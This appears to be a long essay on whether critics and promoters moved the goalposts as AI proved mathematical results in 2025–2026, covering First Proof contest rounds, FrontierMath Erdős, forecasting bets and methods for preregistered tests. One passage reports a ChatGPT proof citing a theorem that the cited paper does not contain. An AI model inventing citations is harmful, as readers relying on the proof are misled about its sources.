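Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, commented on AI often enough for us to follow his views closely. After the olympiad medals in July 2025, he asked in a post whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (reprinted in Willison, 2025). He listed obstacles such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but said some or all of them might be solved soon.

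In January 2026 he went on a podcast from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, to discuss the hardest problems AI could solve. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he put the models of the time at "about the level of a contest problem". In February he told Howlett that parts of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual result. In March he said on Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026) that there were some "exciting leading indicators" but nothing revolutionary yet.

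Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* quotes Litt as calling the unit distance disproof the first result an AI had produced autonomously "that I find exciting in itself", as opposed to a leading indicator. He had drawn the same distinction in March, and now acknowledged that a result met his standard. By September, he was writing in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) that AI systems were autonomously resolving major open questions, and that he expected the trend to continue for another year.

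Litt's view of what mathematics is for did not change as AI got better at proving theorems. On the radio in March, he said that his goal was to understand mathematics, and that the most influential mathematics is not really about proving theorems. The September essay likewise argues that proving theorems was never the goal, because a computer could start from the axioms and generate theorems forever, regardless of what they meant.

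Litt also advises universities against a kind of goalpost-moving, which is shifting rewards toward building theories, asking questions and explaining because he thinks AI is arguably still worse than people at these. He argues that models improve faster than universities adapt, and that universities can adjust later if some weakness turns out to last.

His "Obviously not" was a normal view in July 2025. Mowshowitz reports that even a week before the Riemann proof, the estimated date for one on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and as recently as July 2026 it was in the 2040s. These figures probably lagged behind what people thought, since many forecasters don't update their numbers. But they suggest that people who follow AI closely were surprised too, so a critic's surprise is not in itself a sign of prejudice. Some had become more careful by then. The evening before the announcement,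 a dinner companion asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more.

Gowers opened his 8 May post by saying he had just made "a fairly large revision" in his opinion of the models. He recalled that mathematicians could at first laugh off the solved Erdős problems because many of the answers were already in the literature, but that "little by little the laughter has become quieter". He had not yet seen a game-changing idea from a model, and he didn't know whether his experience would extend beyond combinatorics. He expected his comments to go out of date within months. The unit distance disproof came 12 days later, and Understanding AI quotes him as calling it "a milestone in AI mathematics".

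In August, Gowers suggested that models still lacked a sense of which approaches to abandon early. A new reservation raised after a success deserves some suspicion. But he proposed an experiment that could count against his explanation, and he expected the weakness to disappear quite soon, so he was not protecting his view from evidence.

Gowers did raise one standard in May, the one for new researchers. Supervisors used to start PhD students with a fairly gentle open problem. Now that models can solve many of these, he wrote, a new researcher has to prove something that a model can't prove on its own, although the student may use a model to do it. This standard will rise as models improve. That might discourage students, but it doesn't reduce the credit due to AI, since the standard rises only because AI is succeeding.

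Aaron Pixton published an assessment of language models in August 2025 and another in August 2026 that links to the first, so readers can easily check how his views changed. In the later one, he estimates that 2026 was the year when some uses of AI began to help his understanding of mathematics enough to outweigh the time they took, though the effect was still small. He names the unit distance disproof as one of his two favourite AI results, but warns that models still rarely succeed on problems that there is reason to think are hard.

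Journalists can also revise their judgments openly. Howlett wrote in Scientific American in February that AI was "nowhere near" solving major open problems, and that no AI proof so far would have created a buzz if a person had written it. In May, the magazine reported that the unit distance disproof would probably have appeared in the field's top journal if people had done it alone. This is weaker evidence than one person's record because a magazine has many writers, but the magazine did report that AI had met the standard.

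### Critics whose standards stayed the same or grew

In April 2026 Bessis judged mathematics by the understanding it produces, as Thurston had in 1994. Physics World reported the same view from him in late May, just after the unit distance disproof. He may be wrong about what matters, but he did not change his standard to avoid admitting that AI had met it.

Some mathematicians value the work itself, and they said so long before AI could do any of it. Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse* (2026) reports that Pierre Deligne, when he won the Abel Prize, said he chose research after learning that "one could earn one's living by playing". An AI proof can't satisfy or refute someone who does mathematics for that reason.

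It is less clear whether the Association for Human Mathematics changed its standards. In October it objected to OpenAI's release by saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied by imagining the English mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same objection to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who had sent him pages of new identities. In November the association objected that nobody could understand the Riemann proof or be fully certain of it. The two objections are compatible, so we can't conclude that the association dropped the first because AI had answered it. A better proof could answer the November objection but not the October one, since mathematicians still wouldn't have asked for the work.

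Riehl's list of demands grew. In August 2025 she asked for formal proofs. The start-up Harmonic had already posted formal solutions to five of the six olympiad problems, but Riehl pointed out that the questions had to suit the models' limitations and that the models still needed days. In a set of slides, she draws on her experience as a journal editor to explain that "pretty good is not good enough" because a single minor error can turn a conclusion from true to false.

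By the March 2026 Science Friday interview, she also wanted an explanation. An AI that produces a large and difficult proof "has not finished its job", she said, agreeing with what she took to be Litt's point. Her reason was that mathematicians have a strong norm against posting a proof unless they believe it, and we can't rely on a language model to follow it.

Riehl added this demand two months before the unit distance disproof, so it cannot have been a response to the big results. Those results have met her demand for formal proof better than her demand for human understanding. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem has a Lean proof, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that extracting any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript had been very difficult. The Riemann proof also passed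 the formal check but came without an explanation. If Riehl called both proofs unfinished, she would be applying the standard she set in March.

She also said in the same interview that AI had not yet come up with interesting problems or "new mathematical universes to explore". Some people in the AI industry also think this matters. François Charton, who works for the AI company Axiom Math, told Physics World in May that theory-building was "completely out of reach right now" and would remain so for some time.

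### Gary Marcus

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closest to replacing a standard after AI met it. In July 2025 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the olympiad scores "awfully impressive". But in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, they also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that there would be AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year. They wrote that AI had only ever proved one theorem of middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996.

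Ten months later, a model disproved the unit distance conjecture in response to a straightforward query. Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*. He also wrote that "we have a numerator but not a denominator" and reasonably asked how many attempts had failed.

In October OpenAI gave a denominator, about 4,000 problems. The next day, Marcus (2026) still wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that "we know nothing about the failure rate". By his own account he was writing in extreme haste before a long flight. Some of his other complaints were sound, since OpenAI had not described the model's design or training. But he didn't acknowledge that the company had answered an important part of the question he asked in May.

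In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, published in November, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He then argued that it had needed extensive guidance from a brilliant mathematician and that, as far as he had heard, it introduced no new techniques or concepts. He compared it to Deep Blue, as a feat of brute force that might not apply to much else.

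His questions became more demanding. In 2025 he pointed out that AI had proved no important theorems on its own. After AI proved one, he asked about failure rates. After it resolved the most famous conjecture of all, he asked about human guidance and new concepts. None of the three 2026 posts mentions the "pure fantasy" remark.

But Marcus and Davis didn't clearly change their standard. They mentioned the Robbins conjecture as a reason to doubt Schmidt, and never said that another theorem would convince them. Schmidt's one-year deadline had also passed before the largest results came, and a single disproof, however good, doesn't make a model a world-class mathematician. Marcus and Davis may therefore have been right about the deadline, though "fantasy" was a poor description of something so close.

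Marcus's main doubt throughout has been whether AI's success in mathematics will extend beyond it. In July 2025 he saw little reason to assume that the companies' methods would work on other kinds of problem. In October 2026 he wrote that OpenAI's system might be a real step towards general intelligence or might have no use outside mathematics. In November he noted that Lean can check a proof but nothing similar can check most work in business or biology, and said he had predicted in 2024 that AI would do better where answers can be verified. Progress in those other fields would test his doubt much better than more theorems, which would provide little evidence either way.

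Marcus has also kept one mathematical criterion the same. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) listed five tasks for a public bet about human-level AI, one of which was to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus and Brundage (2024) described this task in almost the same words two and a half years later in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

The table sets out the record for the six people whose statements allow the closest comparison.

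| Person | Earlier statement | Result | Next statement, or what we can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | October 2025: the "solved" problems already had published solutions | Unit distance disproof, with no earlier solution | Supported the claim in the companion paper |
| Litt | March 2026: AI successes are leading indicators, and none is revolutionary | Unit distance disproof | Called it exciting in itself |
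| Gowers | Early May 2026: no game-changing ideas yet | Unit distance disproof | Called it a milestone, and in August suggested a remaining weakness |
| Bessis | April 2026: understanding matters, not theorems by themselves | Unit distance disproof | Same view |
| Riehl | August 2025: formal proof; March 2026: an explanation as well | Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, which have the formal part but are hard to understand | Her statements predate both proofs, so they can't show a later change |
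| Marcus | July 2025: AI has proved one middling theorem on its own | Unit distance disproof and Riemann proof | Praised both, then asked for more |

### How far six critics can represent the rest

Four of the six critics either openly changed their assessment or applied the same standard before and after a major result. So not all critics move the goalposts, but we can't tell from six cases how many do. If we count Marcus as the only one of the six who did, then even if the six were a random sample of critics, a 90% confidence interval for the share who move the goalposts would run from about 1% to 58%.

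These commentators are prominent people who publish under their own names and know readers can look up what they wrote last year, so they are not a random sample. Bloom and Gowers also saw the unit distance result early, at OpenAI's invitation, and had time to study it before they commented. An anonymous commenter who calls every new result trivial has much less to lose by changing standards and is much harder to follow from one result to the next.

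Juhász's impression that mathematicians stopped valuing solved problems once AI could solve them may still be correct. Confirming it would require finding mathematicians who praised problem-solving for its own sake before 2025 and asking them what they think now. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that mathematicians who always cared more about theories are now getting more attention.

The same rule applies to promoters. OpenAI announced its Erdős results in October 2025 without making sure they were new. Seven months later, it released the unit distance disproof with a paper by outside experts. The second announcement met a higher standard of evidence, perhaps partly because of Bloom's public criticism.

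### Why people discount unwelcome evidence

Psychologists have tested whether people judge evidence by its conclusion. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, while the other compared neighbouring states with different laws.

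The psychologists swapped the findings for half of the students, so each method supported the death penalty for some students and counted against it for others. Students on both sides thought the study they agreed with was more convincing and better conducted. Since the methods were the same for both sides, the students must have been judging them partly by their results, a tendency called biased assimilation. The students also reported that reading the mixed evidence had strengthened their original opinions.

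Later experiments supported only part of this. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues found the same bias in how people rated the studies. But when they measured people's opinions before and after, instead of asking how much those opinions had changed, they found that the two sides had not moved further apart. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They found almost no sign that unwelcome evidence backfires, and people on both sides tended to move a little in the direction of the evidence they read.

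These experiments apply only loosely to AI mathematics. The students read summaries of studies they couldn't check, whereas a mathematician can check a proof or run Lean. A Lean proof leaves little room for bias about whether a theorem is true, but there is much more room for bias about whether the theorem is important or its ideas are new, which are the questions critics and promoters now disagree on most.

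Extra suspicion can also be reasonable. On Science Friday, Litt said he counted about 12 papers from September 2025 that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, in the title or abstract. As far as he could tell, 11 were AI-generated nonsense. That experience is a good reason to doubt the next AI proof of a famous conjecture, but only until independent checkers have accepted it.

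In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested two ways of reducing the bias. Telling some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. Telling others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result largely removed the bias. A critic who thinks the Riemann proof reveals little about AI because Alpöge guided it could similarly ask whether they would have counted months of failed work by Alpöge and Claude as evidence that AI can't do serious mathematics.

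## What happened when tests were set in advance?

People can also guard against this bias by setting the test before they know the result. Between 2022 and 2026, mathematicians and forecasters did this through organised contests, bets and, in one case, a blog post. How much they learned depended largely on how precise the terms were and who ran and judged the test.

### The first round of First Proof

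On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted the ten lemmas of First Proof online and gave everyone about a week to try them with AI. They already had a short proof of each lemma, so a failure couldn't be blamed on an impossible question. They kept these proofs encrypted until the deadline, so a model shouldn't have been able to look up the answers.

The test by Abouzaid and colleagues covered only proving, not choosing questions or building theories. They tried about 20 questions on public models before settling on ten, which they said were too few for a benchmark. They set no grading scheme because they wanted to learn how such a test should work.

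The first reports were discouraging. Howlett (2026) wrote on 14 February, in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, that public models had given the organisers confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct. Someone had already published a nearly identical proof for question 9. An archived copy of one organiser's website also contained a sketch of a proof for question 1, but the models failed to complete it. OpenAI had used an unreleased model and believed six of its ten answers were probably right, but mathematicians had already pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six.

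Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI abandoned its answer to question 2 and counted at least five answers as probably correct. AI's results looked much better by mid-March, when Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* credited OpenAI with five correct answers and Google with six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together the two companies had solved about eight of the ten questions, some perhaps only partially. Everyone else, using public models, had solved three.

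Both counts are fair, but the early "two" covers public models in the organisers' own tests, while the later "eight" combines the results of two companies' private systems, neither of which solved more than six questions. Experts also needed weeks to read the answers. Daniel Litt told the magazine that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with the correct proofs.

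Counting the solved problems could be hard, as it was for Question 7, which is about certain groups of symmetries. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classes one answer from Google's system, Aletheia, as invalid and another as valid. The invalid answer contains two proofs. The first has an error that is easy to miss, and the second depends on the first. A checker may also report a gap where there is none if they don't know that specialists take for granted a condition the question doesn't state. The rules did not say whether a system that gives one wrong answer and one right answer has solved the problem.

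The bigger dispute was about human help. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and picked the best of several attempts at some questions. The model was also still in training. It could solve questions 9 and 10 at first, and at least three more as training went on. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

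The introduction to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post by Kolda, one of the organisers, calls help from mathematicians "strictly against the rules", but nobody enforced the rules. Google said that its method involved no human intervention, but outsiders could not check this. The companies' lead over the public could have come from better models, better software around the models, or help from mathematicians. The evidence therefore fitted both a critic's view that people deserved the credit and a promoter's view that the AI did.

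### The second round

The organisers tightened the rules for the second round, which was announced in March and graded in June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran every system themselves, gave it up to 24 hours and allowed no further human input. Only systems that used public models could enter. About 30 specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, because the organisers had given the systems animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only "minor revisions", meaning the referee would trust a specialist to fix any mistakes without a second check.

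These rules kept out some of the strongest models. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, the organisers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal systems. OpenAI was the only big company to take part. The June scores therefore reflect the models available to the public at the time. They came out three weeks after an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

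Seven questions were solved by at least one of the four systems. ProofCouncil, built by a team mainly from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, did best. It has several models check and improve ChatGPT's answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven" and that of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone as four or five. The scores are ranges because some answers fell on the border between minor and major revisions, which left some room for argument even though the grading was blind and used written categories.

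The most useful new rule was that contributors should describe in advance how novel their proof was and how hard the question was. Richard Schwartz's question was about Möbius bands, the loops you get by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and joining its ends. If the strip is too short, the paper would have to pass through itself. Schwartz had recently proved that the length must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times the width, settling a question open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he set a variant in which the band consists of triangles that can change shape in certain ways.

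Schwartz wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. He added that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his earlier proof. Two did not cite his paper, though in places they copied its terminology and the letters he used as labels.

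By the standard Schwartz had set in advance, this was the less impressive kind of success. The models could recognise a relevant proof and apply it in a new setting, which is useful, but they had not found the central idea themselves. Without that standard, a promoter might have announced that AI had solved a variant of a 50-year-old problem, and a critic might have called the proof plagiarism.

The time people had needed to solve questions 4 and 5 was a poor guide to whether AI could solve them. Question 5 concerned an equation for heat flow with random disturbances, and its contributors had needed four to five weeks and a team with the right mix of expertise. ProofCouncil solved it by a different route, which impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on question 4, though its contributor, Larry Guth, had needed only about two weeks of part-time work. ChatGPT's attempted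 proof relied on a theorem attributed to an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem.

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, gave a different explanation in Castelvecchi (2026), *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. She thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. This fits the view that models mostly recombine material from their training data, although the solution to question 5 is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of that view.

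Question 3 was flawed in a different way, because nobody knows its full answer. The task was to find every probability p for which a certain inequality always holds. The contributors could prove it for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil missed their main idea but proved the inequality for other values, such as 2/7 and 2/9, and some of these results appear to be new. The referees reasonably passed its answer, so the question counted as "solved" even though ProofCouncil had not found the answer that the organisers had kept secret.

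Castelvecchi's headline also claims more than the test could show, because no group of mathematicians took the test under the same conditions. Each question came from people who had already solved it, so the human score was ten out of ten by design. A fair contest would give the same questions to specialists who had not seen them, with a fixed time to answer.

### The third round

First Proof (2026) announced the results of its third round on 14 October. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages, and the referees deducted marks for wrong answers, so a blank scored better than a wrong answer. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new questions. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, for a total of $36. For the first time, every question was solved by at least one system.

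| | Round 1, February | Round 2, June | Round 3, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Mostly the participants | The organisers | The organisers |
| Who judged | Informal discussion | About 30 blind referees | About 30 blind referees |
| OpenAI's model | At least 5, with some human help | 4 or 5 | 7 |
| Best system | 6, one of them disputed | 6 or 7 | 9 |
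| Solved by at least one system | About 8, some partially | 7 | 10 |

The other three systems did much worse. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives four to MerLean, three to Anthropic's Siege and none to Humanize, the only one that used a model anyone can download. Siege scored three partly because it was cautious; First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that it left some questions unanswered. Critics and promoters could each cite an accurate score from this test to support their case, if critics cited only Humanize and promoters only ProofCouncil.

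First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more questions than in June, based on the higher of the two June counts. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the rounds, because both the questions and the scoring changed. Still, the limit on proof length rose, so there is no sign that the organisers made the test easier.

The referees also gave separate marks for exposition and citations, so the different meanings of "slop" can be tested individually. GPT-6 Astra got seven questions right but cited earlier work adequately in only four of its ten answers. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks for exposition. By October, First Proof had given much stronger support to the charges that AI proofs are badly written and fail to credit earlier work than to the charge that they are wrong.

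None of these scores measures whether AI can build theories. Many critics now ask for a test of that ability, but even sympathetic specialists do not yet know how to design one. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

### A fixed list of open problems

Every First Proof question is known to have a fairly short answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used open problems, which may not have one. Thomas Bloom went through 652 open problems in the Erdős database and chose 68 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems then tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with no human guidance and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

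This design addresses several common complaints. Nobody could hide the failures, because the list was fixed beforehand, and nobody had to argue over whether a proof was correct, because Lean checked it. However, a correct proof in ordinary language doesn't count if the model can't translate it into Lean within the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom also acknowledge that their method can't show how much of a solution was already in the literature.

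The result doesn't fully support either side. The system solved two hard open problems on demand, for at most $300 each, which is more than doing exercises. But it failed on the other 66, and someone who had read only the 2026 announcements would probably have expected a higher score. OpenAI's October success rate of about 9% does not contradict this result, because the company tried a different list of problems under different conditions.

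### Olympiad gold

In early 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky made one of the earliest bets on AI mathematics. They published their probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They staked reputation instead of money, and Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold.

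A bit here means a factor of two. Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so if it happened, an onlooker should multiply the odds that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster by at least two. If it did not happen, the odds would shift toward Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84% or less. Christiano therefore stood to lose more credibility than he could gain, which is normal for someone who calls an event unlikely.

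The wording left the deadline unclear, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the forecasting site Manifold, Christiano said that this was the largest source of confusion and that his own estimate for the end of 2025 had at one point been below 4%. To handle such problems, Manifold's market would pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

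The ambiguity hardly mattered, because two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems in July. If the first success had come in November, on old contest papers, both men could have claimed to be right.

Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) Few people who make predictions about AI also write down how much a surprising result should change their estimates.

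The medals were good evidence about who had forecast better in 2022, but they revealed little about what had changed in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed.

### A bet on research papers

In March 2025 Litt made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts, according to his statement reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He gave Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1, which would make Litt money on average only if his chance of losing was below 25%.

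*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) requires the papers to be in number theory and to match the standard of *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal. The AI can use up to $100,000 of computing per paper but gets no detailed mathematical guidance, and the deadline is March 2030. A brilliant AI paper in geometry would count under Litt's description but not under Besiroglu's.

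Both versions make Litt the judge, which is risky because he is also a party to the bet, but so far he has judged against his own interest. In February 2026, four years before the deadline and before any of that year's famous results, he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet."

The October proof of the weaker Riemann hypothesis looks like a strong candidate under Besiroglu's wording. It is number theory, and OpenAI's October results cost far less than $100,000 each on average. But the bet is about what models are capable of producing, and OpenAI found this proof among about 4,000 attempts on different problems. Neither description sets a limit on how often a model may fail and still count as capable. The full Riemann proof is a weaker candidate, because Alpöge guided the work and released code instead of a paper.

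### Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis

Few people seem to have risked much on the most famous result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An anonymous commenter on Aaronson's post about the proof recalled a one-penny bet, made on the same blog, about whether somebody would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027. The commenter won and told the other party to keep the penny, "as agreed, because it happened in 2026". The stake was so small that the bet shows very little about how confident either of them was.

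In July 2025, Willison reprinted Litt's remark that an AI proof was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. The proof came 16 months later. The remark is harder to score than Litt's bet because readers can disagree about whether 16 months falls within "the horizon", and because a proof that hardly anyone could foresee would not have been "clearly" on it.

Forecasting sites ask for dates, which helps, but people often misread the answers. If the Metaculus estimate of 2035 for an AI proof of the hypothesis was a median, forecasters thought a proof was as likely before 2035 as after. A proof in 2026 should count against their forecast, but how much depends on the probability they gave to 2026, which cannot be worked out from the median.

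A test's terms can also be too strict. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* lists a related question about when an AI "operating independently" would solve a Millennium Prize Problem and have the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Forecasters once expected March 2034. The Riemann proof, as released, does not qualify, because a mathematician guided it and no journal could referee 17 million lines of code. The journal requirement probably seemed sensible when someone wrote it, because mathematicians normally confirmed proofs through peer review. Lean now gives a stronger check of correctness in a day, so the question could stay open long after everyone accepts that the theorem is true.

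### Gowers's cap-set test

In his August post, which The Next Web dates to the 12th, Gowers suggested that models lacked a "nose" for promising approaches. He wrote that he would be confident they had acquired one if an AI produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That solution surprised him because it far surpassed the previous best bounds, used a method utterly different from anything he had thought of trying, and was followed by a flurry of activity as people found out what the technique could do.

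The card game SET illustrates the cap-set problem. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three options. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The deck has 3⁴ = 81 cards, and the largest collection that contains no set has 20. The general problem is to find how large such a collection can be when each card has n features and the deck has 3ⁿ cards.

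Before 2016, the best upper limit for cap sets was the size of the whole deck divided by slightly more than n, or roughly a thousand for cards with 1,000 features. Then Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach found a new method for a similar problem, and Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt soon used it to lower the limit to about 2.756ⁿ. With 1,000 features, that is the size of the deck divided by more than 10³⁶.

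The argument takes only a few pages. In a version due to Tao, it goes roughly like this:

1. Number the options for each feature 0, 1 and 2. Three cards form a set exactly when their numbers for every feature add up to a multiple of 3.
2. Take a collection with no set and make a three-dimensional table with an entry for every choice of three cards from it, allowing repeats. Write 1 if the numbers add up in this way and 0 if they don't. The only 1s are on the diagonal, where all three choices are the same card.
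3. Building such a diagonal table out of a certain kind of simple piece takes at least as many pieces as there are cards.
4. A polynomial formula for the table shows that about 3 × 2.756ⁿ pieces are enough, so the collection can't have more cards than that.

The method is not technically hard by research standards, but specialists had worked on the problem for decades without seeing it. Within months, others had used it on a well-known problem about overlapping families of sets and had shown that one proposed route to faster matrix multiplication could not work. The example suits Gowers's purpose because he wanted methods that are "difficult to stumble on by accident" and that seem natural in hindsight, whereas a fast machine might find a long, laborious proof by trying everything.

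Gowers's test is partly precise. Anyone can compare the old and new bounds and check later papers for a flurry of activity. But the middle condition depends on what Gowers had thought of, so only he can apply it, and he admitted that such a proof is hard to define exactly. "I think we'll recognise it when we see it," he wrote. Someone determined never to recognise one could use that as an excuse, but this is less of a worry with Gowers because he already expected models to pass the test quite soon.

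He knew and admired OpenAI's August results when he set the test a few days later, so he evidently did not think that the non-sofic group had passed it, even though follow-up papers came quickly. The October proof about the zeta function clearly meets the first condition but looks weaker on the others, because it mainly combined two existing methods and the first follow-ups improved the bound only slightly. The second condition cannot be judged for the full Riemann proof until number theorists can explain its most important step.

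Gowers described a test that would convince him that models had good judgement if they passed it, but he did not say that they lack it until they pass. Even a model with excellent judgement might go a long time without producing anything comparable, because people rarely do either. The example Gowers gave was from ten years earlier.

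## How can a fair test be written before the result is known?

Gowers's cap-set test can count only in AI's favour, and only Gowers can apply it. A public dispute needs a test that could come out against either side and that other people can run. Medical researchers, psychologists and philosophers of statistics have worked for decades on how to design such tests, and mathematicians can use their methods.

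### Tools from other sciences

Preregistration means publishing the question, the method and the planned analysis before collecting any data. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials of treatments for heart disease and its risk factors, all with the same American public funder, from before and after public registration began in 2000. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Treatments may have changed too, but before registration researchers could more easily measure many outcomes and report the one that looked best. Similarly, a critic of AI can choose a test after seeing which weakness a new proof has, and a promoter can choose one after seeing which problems a model solves.

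The philosopher Deborah Mayo adds in her 2018 book *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. A critic might say that models can't write readable proofs and cite a page of the 17-million-line Riemann proof as evidence. That page would be just as hard to read even if models could write readable proofs when asked, so the critic's claim has not passed a severe test. A promoter's claim that models write well hasn't passed one either if the promoter searched through thousands of proofs to find an elegant one.

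In an adversarial collaboration, a term that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized, people who disagree design the test together. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez kept getting opposite results about whether people commit more to goals they helped set. They planned a series of experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator. Much of the disagreement came from how they had treated the people who had no say in their goals. Latham had given them reasons for the goal, while Erez had just told them the goal.

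People can disagree about AI simply because they tested different systems for different amounts of time. A critic who tries a free chatbot once and a promoter who runs an expensive system for a day may both accurately report what they saw.

### The procedure, step by step

1. State the dismissal as a capability claim. "AI mathematics is shallow" could mean almost anything, but "specialists can find every important step of most AI proofs in earlier papers" could turn out to be false. If the critic's real complaint is a value claim, the critic should admit that now.

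2. Name an observation that would be unlikely if the claim were true and fairly likely if it were false. An observation that is unlikely either way will probably never arrive, and its absence will prove nothing.

3. Fix the problems, the closing date, the permitted human help and the judges. This includes the model and the budget. According to *From Solvers to Research*, OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, so success there tells a user little about what a single query can do. If people may help the model, they should publish the full transcript, as Abouzaid and colleagues requested in the first round of First Proof.

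4. Record all attempts, including failures. *From Solvers to Research* cites audits which found that many evaluations of AI agents leave out failed or skipped runs, and that other ways of counting them can change the scores materially. Critics should keep the same records. Someone who posts a model's absurd answer should say how many sensible answers came before it.

5. Run the same test on human work from the same period, using the same rule to choose it.

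6. Hide the authors' identity from the judges where possible. Afterwards, ask the judges to guess who wrote each text, which will show whether the hiding worked.

7. Write down how far each possible outcome would move each side. Anyone whose confidence would stay the same whatever happened is not making the claim under test, and should go back to the first step.

The choice of problems needs particular care, because even a reasonable choice can favour one side. For First Proof's June round, Abouzaid and colleagues first tried the candidate questions on several public models, which solved none of the ten questions later used in the test. This was a sensible way to avoid questions with standard answers, but it also tilted the test against similar models. The scores are therefore little evidence of how often AI can solve a typical lemma from someone's research. The people who supplied the questions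 also had to promise not to work for AI companies between March and September, to reduce a different bias.

*From Solvers to Research* sorts the evidence about an AI result into six dimensions, and warns that strength in one does not make up for gaps in another. The table lists what to record, based on these dimensions.

| Dimension | What to record | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the target | The exact problem, and how someone compared it with any formal version | A system proves an easier statement that looks similar |
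| Correctness | Which statements a computer or an expert checked | A check of one lemma passes for a check of the whole paper |
| Workflow and resources | The model, prompts, tools, budget and rule for stopping | People compare a huge private system with a cheap public one |
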